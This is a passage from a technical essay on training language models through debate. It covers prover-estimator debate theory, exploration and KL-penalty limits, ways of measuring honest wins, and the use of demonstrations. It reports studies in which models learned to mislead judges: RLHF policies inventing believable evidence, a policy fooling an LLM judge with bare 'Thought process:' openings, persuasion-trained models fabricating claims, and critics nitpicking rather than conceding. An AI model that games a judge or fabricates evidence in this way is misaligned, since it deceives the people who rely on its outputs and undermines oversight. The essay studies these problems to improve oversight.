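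The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier versions of debate, the opponent chose which subclaim to attack, so it needed to know where the flaw was. In this version, the prover chooses the subclaim and has to show where the estimator is wrong.

Suppose the prover claims that a hard-to-factor number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. The estimator knows that the number is not prime. It gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so its estimates are consistent with the number not being prime. To gain anything, the prover must find an interval where 90% is wrong and know whether it is too high or too low. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average it gains nothing.

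This design can make honest provers lose, because an estimator can defeat some sound arguments by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is $\rho$-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

A claim about the balance of scientific evidence can easily meet this condition. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives $\rho = 4$.

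If the prover presents the forty-step proof as forty subclaims, $\rho$ is 40, because someone can be certain that one step is wrong while having only 2.5% doubt about each. An honest prover with a valid proof could therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this risk because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer than accepting both. For mathematical claims, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

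Their main theorem has two halves. In a debate with $d$ rounds, a prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims and has a stable way to break down the question can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. Against a prover that answers a fraction $a$ of questions correctly, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to

$$\frac{a}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is an error that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. If $\eta$ is small enough, a prover loses money by lying more often. The estimator needs only modestly more computation than the prover, provided that each round has few subclaims. With $q$ subclaims per round, the bound on its size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion when $q$ is 10.

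The result also affects how soon training gets a useful signal. In naive recursive debate, an honest debater that picks subclaims at random catches a single hidden flaw about once in $q^d$ debates. In the new protocol, this takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates. With ten subclaims, four rounds and $\rho = 4$, that is about 256 debates instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. When $\rho$ is as large as $q$, as in the forty-step proof, the new protocol is no faster.

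None of this establishes that training will find the good strategies. The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its proof builds one with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step. Nobody can run that procedure on questions whose answers we can't get, so a real estimator has to learn from rewards and might never learn to distribute its uncertainty sensibly. The prover also has to find a stable breakdown of the question. One is enough, but training can't reward it until the prover has tried it.

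Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. A low payoff would show that something had gone wrong, but a high one is reassuring only if the estimator is playing close to its best. Otherwise, the prover could get a high payoff by lying to an estimator that never learned to discount false claims. The researchers recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, which should help. Their July 2026 revision still left open how to turn the protocol into practical training for language models.

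### What training against a judge has found

If plausible false arguments are easier to find than honest ones, models trained to win a judge's approval should become more convincing without becoming more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a policy against a reward model that predicts human ratings.

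The researchers used two small models of that period, each with about seven billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and gave ten computing students ten minutes to judge each program.

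After training, people approved of more of the models' outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but correctness hardly changed. Wen and colleagues also measured how often people accepted a wrong output, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Set-up | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
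| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, false arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other by the end. After training, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. A dishonest player can therefore learn to be consistent, so the honest player may lose part of its initial advantage.

A later re-examination considerably weakens this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information by design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole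 story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other aids, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the choice.

They re-ran the set-up with the general reward model, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward rise at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as reward rose. They re-ran only this set-up and did not repeat the human study, so the false-approval figures have been neither replicated nor directly refuted.

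Both results fit the two-strategy example. A policy that can't see the story has almost no honest argument to improve, so training can raise its reward only by making its arguments sound better. When the policy could see the whole story, it was able to reach correct answers, and it learned to give them during training.

Later experiments replaced the human judge with a language model. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy degenerated until it produced only openings such as "Thought process:" and no reasoning. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, kept rewarding these. An honest solution has to compete with the easiest answer the judge will accept, which in this case was only a couple of words long.

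*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied more substantive errors. A small model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers also became more convincing to an untrained copy of the judge, which accepted 65% of them before training and 89% afterwards. The two-strategy example fixed the false argument's win rate at 60%, but in practice that rate can rise during training, and honest play then has to improve even faster to catch up.

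Adding judges from other model families did not solve the problem. A panel of three still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Making the judge commit to its own answer first reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this fix requires a judge that can solve the problems itself, and debate is meant for questions that the judge can't solve.

In the main experiment, Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and the gap between approval and accuracy was 74 percentage points. When the model could reason step by step and was already right about 84% of the time, the gap was only about 9 points. Some of this difference arises because a policy that is seldom wrong has few wrong answers to pass off as right. Zhou suggests multiplying the judge's initial rate of accepting wrong answers by the policy's initial error rate.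 In these experiments, the product ranked the set-ups by how badly training would go wrong. These results all come from one researcher working with small models, so the ranking needs testing elsewhere.

A judge that is hard to persuade doesn't necessarily favour honesty. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded a model only for how far it shifted a listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. By then the model was using false information in nearly every game with the stubborn listener and in 73% of games with a neutral one. If true evidence doesn't shift a listener's belief, the model may first earn reward by inventing stronger evidence.

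Debate adds an opponent with an incentive to expose the falsehood, which none of these experiments included. The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues included such an opponent, called a critic. Without the critic, the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the true answers during training, and the solver's accuracy eventually fell while its reward kept rising. With the critic, that agreement lasted much longer. The solver learned to exploit a weaker judge faster, but an extra round of debate could compensate. Even when a prompt pushed the model towards misaligned behaviour, training made it more accurate.

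A critic can find false arguments too, including spurious objections to correct answers. Kenton and colleagues also found that a critic could learn to convince the judge with the help of the true labels, but only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard to change. Honest criticism may therefore be harder to find than honest solutions, even in a game where debate works.

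The solver in these experiments also had a favourable start, because it could already solve a little under two-thirds of the problems before debate training. A model that uses the honest strategy in only 5% of rollouts starts in a much worse position, and the success of Kenton and colleagues gives little reason to expect that a critic alone would lead it to learn that strategy.

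## Choose and measure the base model

How often a debater plays honestly at the start of training depends on its base model, so a developer can make honest play more likely by choosing a better one.

Without pretraining, reinforcement learning would have almost no honest play to strengthen. Suppose a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. It would write a particular twenty-token sentence, such as a short objection to step 27, about once in $10^{94}$ attempts. A pretrained model that gives each of those tokens a 50% chance would write it about once in a million attempts.

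Programs have learned Go from random play, but the space of possible texts is exponentially larger. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a language model could hardly find any reward without a pretrained starting point. They also see a drawback in starting there. Most text that departs from what the base model would say is nonsense and loses, so training pushes the policy back towards familiar responses. An honest argument that the base model rarely makes has to win despite this pressure.

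### How coverage limits the search

Foster and colleagues give a lower limit on how much sampling this kind of search can require. In their setting, training maximises

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and the KL divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved away from it. The weight $\beta$ sets the size of this KL penalty. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that does best on this objective, the coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of its probability for a response to the base model's:

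$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ ranges over questions and $y$ over responses. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses someone would have to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance, so a large coefficient means poor coverage.

On the hardest problems of this kind, the number of responses $T$ that an algorithm has to sample is at least on the order of

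$$T \gtrsim \min\left\{\, C_{\text{cov}},\; \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right) \right\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The only escape is to ask for the reward of a sizeable fraction of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text. The proof hides one good response among many bad ones. An algorithm can try parameter settings until one happens to favour the hidden response, but the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Otherwise it has to draw about $C_{\text{cov}}$ responses from the base model.

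### A KL penalty can make honesty not worth learning

Suppose the base model makes the winning argument once in a million attempts, a win pays 1 and everything else pays 0. The optimal policy reweights the base model according to reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, this multiplies the odds of the winning argument by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The optimal policy then makes the argument 99.8% of the time. The coverage coefficient is about a million, and so is the bound. At 512 rollouts per training step, a million samples take nearly 2,000 steps. (The formal theorem halves the exponent, so it guarantees only about 22,000 samples here, up to a constant factor. Anyone who simply samples from the base model will still wait for a million on average.)

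With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise only by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the optimal policy makes the argument about 2% of the time. More exploration would not help, because a policy that made the argument more often would score worse on the training objective. The penalty for moving an argument from one in a million to certainty is $\beta \ln 10^6$, or about $13.8\beta$. This is 1.38 at $\beta = 0.1$, which exceeds the reward for a win, and 0.69 at $\beta = 0.05$, which does not. The sampling bound also falls to about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only because the optimal policy makes the honest argument so rarely.

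The honest strategy is even harder to reach when it competes with a plausible false argument. Suppose the false argument starts at 10% of responses and wins 60% of the time, while the honest one still starts at one in a million and always wins. Even with $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy is honest only about 3% of the time and uses the false argument in nearly all other cases. The honest argument becomes the more common one only when $\beta$ falls below about 0.035. A developer who uses a KL penalty should do this calculation first, since it needs only rough estimates of the two starting probabilities and win rates.

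### Few verdicts or little computation

Foster and colleagues count reward queries separately from samples. In a debate, a reward query is a verdict, which may take an expert an hour, while a sample requires only computation.

Ordinary methods sample from the current policy and send every response to the judge. In the worst case, they need about as many verdicts as the coverage coefficient. Earlier theorists designed methods that seek out informative responses. However poor the coverage, these need only about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ verdicts, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in reward. But nobody knows how to run them in a reasonable time.

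Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs few verdicts, and its computation stays manageable if coverage is good. It works roughly like this:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the base model. Ask for verdicts on a pair only if the difference between its two responses is unlike those already collected.
2. Fit a reward model to the verdicts.
3. Draw many more responses from the base model and keep those that the reward model rates highly, ignoring its ratings for kinds of response on which it has too little data. Send the kept responses to the judge, refit the reward model and repeat.

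The number of samples grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, multiplied by other terms that grow polynomially, but the number of verdicts doesn't depend on coverage.

The filtering at sampling time is essential. Many proposals instead add a novelty bonus to the training objective and then sample from the resulting policy. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no such method can guarantee both few verdicts and a polynomial running time, however the objective is designed.

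### Exploring turn by turn

The last result is the most relevant to debate. It uses the largest probability ratio for any single step, given the steps before it, instead of the ratio for a whole response. A step can be one token or something longer, such as a lemma in a proof. If an honest line needs twenty moves and the base model makes each with probability one half, the ratio is about a million for the whole line but only 2 for each move. An algorithm that explores step by step can then succeed with a number of samples polynomial in the smaller ratio.

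How much exploring by steps saves depends on how the argument's improbability is spread across its moves. If a single strange move makes the argument one in a million, the ratio for that move is also a million, and exploring by steps saves nothing. The critic of the forty-step proof picks out step 27 in 2% of rollouts. Its ratio is about 98 for the whole line and 50 for that one move, so exploring by steps saves at most about a factor of two.

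The algorithm works backwards from the last step and must be able to restart from positions partway through a response. It also needs the optimal policy to have a simple form at every step. Foster and colleagues regard it as a proof of concept because the other terms in its running time are much worse than SpannerSampling's.

All four results concern linear softmax policies, which correspond roughly to a language model in which training can change only the last layer. The reward is fixed, and no opponent adapts. In self-play, an argument that beats the base model may lose to the same model after a thousand more training steps, which changes both the optimal policy and the coverage coefficient. The lower bound also describes a worst case, in which nothing else the model learns brings it closer to the hidden response. Real training may do better if skills carry over between questions.

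### Does training add abilities or concentrate them?

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning improves on the base model. Most measure the improvement with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, pass@1 will rise, but the base model will catch up once both get enough attempts.

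Yue and colleagues found that the base model did catch up. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, and the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. In one run, they followed a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 held-out competition problems:

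| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In a separate test on a 30-problem competition, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all among the 23. The base model's success doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. On a set of easier mathematics problems, the researchers read its solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. At that weight, the penalty for always making an argument that the base model makes one time in a million would be only 0.014, so the drop probably came from how training proceeded rather than from a change in which policy was best.

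One reply is that longer, carefully controlled training can expand what a model is able to solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence for this. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the reported expansion was largest where the starting model was weak. Longer training alone is unlikely to be enough, since pass@256 fell throughout the 450 steps of the run in the table.

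*AuXSpec* also has some of the strongest evidence for expansion. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 samples per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing between 128 and 256 samples, so the starting model may be able to solve some of the 33, but very rarely.

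Other results are mixed, and several are small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after training, a difference of one problem out of 30. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the base and trained models each solved 84 pure mathematics problems when given 64 attempts at each problem; training gained three problems and lost three. On each of two sets of questions where the model could use a search tool, training gained five and lost one. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a different objective solved three problems that neither the base model nor a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved.

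Tasks with many turns seem to leave more room for new abilities, which is encouraging for debate. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from training models on four such tasks, including programming and database queries. The trained models beat the base models at every number of attempts tested, but their individual moves were no better. Given the same position, the trained model chose the better move 46.8% of the time in programming and 42.8% in a small navigation game.

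The improvement came from recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the model's turn, the trained model chose the better move about two-thirds of the time. From such positions, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. On another task, the trained model's individual actions were only slightly unusual for the base model, but its complete successful runs were far more likely under the trained model than under the base model. Foster and colleagues' theory has the same gap between a whole response and its steps. The advantage shrank or even reversed when Zhu and colleagues allowed few turns, so a debate with a tight turn limit might not benefit.

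### Problems the base model never solves

The base model may be able to solve a problem that it has never solved in testing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) warns against treating zero successes in eight rollouts as proof that it can't. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will often fail all eight, but is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256.

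Sampling the base model only a few times weakens some claims that training added a new ability. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent until it did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. The agent also solved some training prompts that the base model had failed all sixteen times. But a base model with a 3% chance of solving a prompt on each attempt would still fail all sixteen 61% of the time.

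*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) started from programming tasks that the model had failed in all 64 attempts, where GRPO has nothing to learn from. The model reviewed its failed attempts and trained on the reviews. After 40 updates, it solved one task 1.75% of the time and another 3.29%. Learning from failures this way would be valuable in debate. But a model that already solved a task 1.75% of the time would fail all 64 attempts about a third of the time, so the 64 failures don't rule out that the model had this success rate before training.

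Cai and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 256 failed attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points across five models. When they also gave the models a few worked solutions from a stronger model, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. By their count, 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems became solvable, while 38 others stopped being solvable. I treat those counts as approximate because, for some models, they don't match the paper's own pass@256 percentages. For one model, the percentages imply about 53 unsolved problems, but their count is 86.

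The most useful experiment for planning a training run is in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice. By changing the training games, they could set how often the base model tried the hammer at that point.

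When the base model rarely switched tools, reinforcement learning made it switch even less. Near the threshold, runs were almost all-or-nothing. The model learned to switch tools on none of the nine puzzle rules in 138 of 210 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some of them in 19.

The researchers could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups with at least one win by the new action:

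$$G = \sum_{g} \left[\,1 - (1 - s_g)^N\,\right]$$

Here $s_g$ is the base model's chance of such a win on the problem that group $g$ attempts, and $N$ is the number of attempts per group. The model had a one in ten chance of learning with 10 expected groups, an even chance with about 35, and a nine in ten chance with 80. At one level of rarity, the model never learned to switch within the original budget because training was too short. When the researchers raised the budget four- or eightfold, 15 of 20 runs learned, almost exactly as many as the formula predicted.

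In the earlier example of 64 groups of eight per step, a forty-move honest line at $q = 0.8$ would reach 35 successful groups after about 500 steps, while a twenty-move line would need about six steps. The threshold of 35 won't carry over exactly, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that it shifts with the learning rate, optimiser and model size. It would probably be higher in a debate where a plausible false argument keeps winning in the meantime.

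### Searching for unusual arguments

A developer can also get more out of a given base model by making its attempts less alike. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure how unusual a response is from the model's own internal activity. They average the activations of its last layer over the response to get a vector $h$, and score its novelty as

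$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

where the $h_j$ are the vectors of the responses already chosen and $\lambda$ is a constant. The score is high if $h$ points in a direction that the earlier responses hardly cover. SpannerSampling uses a similar measure to decide which pairs deserve a verdict.

In their first set of experiments, the researchers drew a large pool of responses, repeatedly picked the most novel one and sent only the picks to a checker. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this made checking more than 50% more efficient on four mathematics and programming benchmarks. The benefit was greatest on hard questions. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their internal representations were poorer. Picking from a pool sampled at high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, didn't help, probably because incoherent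 text also looks novel.

They then added the novelty score to the reward during training. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the resulting model solved as many problems with 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model did with 256. It also avoided most of the loss at large $k$ that Yue and colleagues had found. Such a bonus has no general guarantee because of Foster and colleagues' impossibility result, but it seems to work in practice.

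Selecting from a pool would suit debate, where verdicts are harder to obtain than samples. But the benchmarks had reliable checkers, and a novelty bonus rewards new arguments whether they are true or false. If the judge is easy to persuade, the bonus could help the model find plausible false arguments faster. Tuyls and colleagues list exploration without checkable rewards as an open problem.

### Measure honest wins before training

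Benchmark scores say little about how often a base model will win honestly in a particular game, so a developer should measure that directly.

1. Set up the game as it will be in training, with the same judge, rules, length limits and sampling temperature. Let a copy of the base model play the opponent.
2. Collect questions with known answers and sort them by type. Test each role separately, for example defending a sound proof and criticising an unsound one.
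3. Sample $n$ debates for each question and role, and count the number $c$ in which the model both argues honestly and wins. Someone who knows the answer has to check the honesty.
4. Estimate pass@k with the standard unbiased formula:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

5. Set $k$ to the group size planned for training, and multiply the result by the number of groups that training will spend on such questions. This gives the expected number of groups with an honest win.

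With two honest wins in 256 debates, pass@8 is 6.2%. If training runs 2,000 groups of eight on similar questions, about 123 groups should contain at least one honest win.

The honesty check in step 3 matters more as $k$ grows. If the judge accepts 1% of false arguments, a model that is never honest will appear to have a pass@256 of 92%.

Zero honest wins in 256 debates shows only that the true rate is probably below 1.2%. At a rate of 1%, nearly 8% of groups of eight debates would still include an honest win. To save computation, the developer can draw extra samples only for questions without a success, as *AuXSpec* did. If there is still no win, the move-by-move estimate along a written honest line can show whether one particular move is the cause.

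An average over roles or question types can hide one in which the model almost never wins honestly. If a model wins honestly in 30% of debates as a defender and 0.1% as a critic, its average is 15%, but only 0.8% of the critic's groups will contain an honest win. The critic may need a different base model, or help from demonstrations.

The opponent will also improve during training. The developer can roughly estimate the effect by repeating the measurement against an opponent that generates eight replies at each turn and plays the one the judge rates highest. If the honest wins disappear, the original estimate was too optimistic.

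A developer choosing between base models should compare these results rather than pass@1. Suppose one model always wins honestly on 20% of questions and never on the rest, while another wins honestly 3% of the time on every question. On a task that rewards only honest wins, the first model has a much higher pass@1, but it learns nothing because each of its groups is all wins or all losses. The second gets a training signal from 22% of its groups of eight. For the same reason, a model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning may be a poor starting point for hard questions, even if it looks stronger on a single attempt.

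## Give demonstrations of honest play

If the base model almost never wins honestly in some role, a developer can give it demonstrations, which are examples of good play written by a person or another model. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer trains the model to predict these demonstrations word by word, which makes it more likely to play the same way.

### How imitation reaches rare moves

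For a demonstration $y$ on a question $x$, each imitation step changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Reinforcement learning also weights this term by how often the policy already produces $y$, so it barely raises the probability of a rare argument. Training on a demonstration of the same argument gives the term full weight.

Small improvements on each move compound over the game. If demonstrations raise the chance of each correct move from 0.8 to 0.9, a complete forty-move honest line becomes $(0.9/0.8)^{40}$, or about 111, times as likely. In the earlier example of 64 groups of eight rollouts per step, about seven groups per step would contain an honest win, up from one every fifteen steps.

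When a single move is the obstacle, demonstrations can focus on it. The critic of the forty-step proof picks out step 27 in 2% of rollouts and wins about 1% of the time. If demonstrations of checking every division for a zero denominator raised that rate from 2% to 20%, the critic would win about 10% of the time.

Making honest play more common is not enough if a plausible false argument still wins more often. Suppose imitation raises the share of honest play from 5% to 50%, but honest play still wins 30% of the time and the false argument 60%. In the two-strategy model, honest play falls back to 5% in about ten steps. The debater makes about 1,300 attempts at honest play over the whole run instead of 100, which may or may not be enough practice. Demonstrations help more if they also show how to win, for example with good answers to the opponent's likely replies.

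### Choosing the demonstrations

People can write demonstrations, but slowly. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review code written by ChatGPT. A typical critique took about 50 minutes, so 2,500 of them would take over 2,000 hours.

A stronger model, if one exists, can write demonstrations much faster. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that developers use self-play mainly to produce training data for weaker models. But a frontier developer may have no stronger model to copy, and a strong model's most persuasive speeches aren't necessarily honest. The third option is to train the model on its own successes, which works only if it sometimes succeeds.

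Whole debates show a model how to hold on to one point through several replies, but much of their text demonstrates things the model can already do. With examples of single moves, the developer can focus on moves that had a low success rate in the move-by-move measurement. Some of these examples should start from positions where the model has already made a mistake, because flawless debates never contain such positions. The critic that names step 27 but wrongly attacks the algebra needs to be shown how to concede that the algebra is right and point out that $a = b$ is still possible.

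The number of demonstrations needed depends on how far the model is from winning. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that their small models had an even chance of learning a rare action with about 35 successful groups. With 2,000 groups of eight, that requires an honest-win rate of about 0.22%. On a forty-move line, a model reaches that rate when its chance of making each move correctly rises from 0.80 to 0.86. A debate with a strong false argument would need more demonstrations, but they don't have to make the model good at honest play before reinforcement learning takes over. A developer can add them in batches, measure the honest-win rate after each, and stop when the rate should produce enough wins during training.

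Imitation can also continue during reinforcement learning if the developer adds $\lambda \log \pi(y \mid x)$, computed on the demonstrations, to the training objective. Let $p$ be the share of honest play in the two-strategy example, again with win rates of 30% and 60%. Under plain policy-gradient updates, the reward pushes the log-odds of honest play down at a rate of $0.3\,p(1-p)$, and imitation pushes them up at a rate of $\lambda(1-p)$. These balance when

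$$p = \frac{\lambda}{0.3}$$

With $\lambda = 0.03$, honest play settles at 10% of rollouts instead of disappearing. At 512 rollouts per step, the debater gets about 51 attempts to practise it every step. If its honest play starts to win more than 60% of the time, the reward favours honest play too. However, the debater also keeps copying any weaknesses in the demonstrations.

Cai and colleagues provide the best evidence for mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning. Their models could solve more problems after training with a few worked solutions, but those problems involved no opponent.

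### An early full example: debates about short stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that training language models to win debates made a judge more accurate. An attempt with Claude the year before had shown no significant gain. The models are now old, but the experiment ran the full training sequence of imitation followed by self-play.

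The debates were about multiple-choice questions on short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only what they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, with two speeches each. Training had two stages:

1. **Imitation.** Llama3-8B, a small open model, trained on 2,574 debate speeches. Human debaters had written 564 of them, and GPT-4-Turbo had written the other 2,010, each the best of 32 candidates. The researchers mixed in 1,716 general examples so that the model would not forget how to follow instructions.
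2. **Self-play.** Whenever it was the chosen debater's turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Training then made the speech that led to the better result more likely relative to the other.

The second stage used a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of responses. If the judge ended up with average confidence $C_0$ in the debater's side after one speech and $C_1$ after the other, the model learned to prefer the first with probability

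$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(C_0-C_1)}}$$

If one speech left the judge 70% confident and the alternative left it 50% confident, the training target for the first speech was about 80%. The researchers ran two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs. They penalised drift from the imitation-trained model and added a small imitation term. This term trained the model to copy whichever speech the judge had favoured, so it wouldn't have protected honest play if the judge had preferred something else.

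The final model beat the imitation-only model in 82.5% of debates, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on its debates. For comparison, the researchers trained a *consultant*, which argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The consultant went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time, but the judge became no more accurate.

They also tested ways of giving the judge both sides without any exchange between them:

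| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge hearing both sides. Refutation seems to have added little, since the judge was just as accurate after debates with only one speech per side. The trained debaters did use more evidence, quoting 96% more words than the imitation-only model.

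This is good evidence that a debater can learn to argue more usefully, but weak evidence that it will learn to choose the honest side. The researchers assigned the positions, and self-play rewarded convincing defences of right and wrong answers equally. The demonstrations also covered both sides, with about six speeches per debate, so roughly half of the speeches argued for a wrong answer. When the researchers let the imitation-trained model choose which answer to defend, it chose the right one 66% of the time, but the later training didn't reward that choice.

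In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael acknowledged that debate had so far made the supervisor more accurate but had not yet been used to train the models themselves to be more accurate. He expected that training to need a lot of human feedback and investment comparable to existing RLHF pipelines.

By 2026, Kenton and colleagues had removed the assigned answers and found that the solver's own accuracy improved. They set up the solver and critic roles with prompts, and one version told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. This critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it nitpicked just as much as a critic prompted to attack. Conceding gave votes to the solver, so training discouraged it. Honest concessions learned from demonstrations would come under the same pressure, so a developer who wants the behaviour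 to last has to reward it.

### Insert an error and write the critique

A developer who puts a mistake into a sound argument knows what an honest critic should say about it without having to search for the flaw. For example, the developer could make a version of the forty-step proof by taking a valid proof that assumes $a \neq b$, deleting the assumption, and writing an objection to the step that divides by $a-b$.

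McAleese and colleagues used this idea at OpenAI to train a critic of computer code, in four steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. They checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. They ranked their own explanation alongside three critiques written by models.
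4. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, and then trained the critic against it with reinforcement learning.

The known bugs made it much easier to tell a good critique from one that only sounded good. In an automated evaluation, critics trained without known bugs did far worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspected that raters without a reference bug disagreed more, and that this made the reward model worse. The contractor's explanation helped raters compare critiques, but a developer could also use it as a demonstration.

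The skill carried over to naturally occurring errors, where raters preferred the critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a contractor agreed that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. A second rater working without critiques marked similar answers down only 6% of the time.

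But the critic still invented problems much more often than human reviewers did. In a debate, an invented problem is a plausible false argument, and training on inserted errors can encourage the critic to make such arguments. If every proof in the training set contains a flaw, the critic can learn to claim there is one every time. If only one in ten real proofs is flawed, nine in ten of those claims will be false. The training set therefore also needs proofs without flaws, with demonstrations in which the critic checks the steps and reports that it found no flaws.

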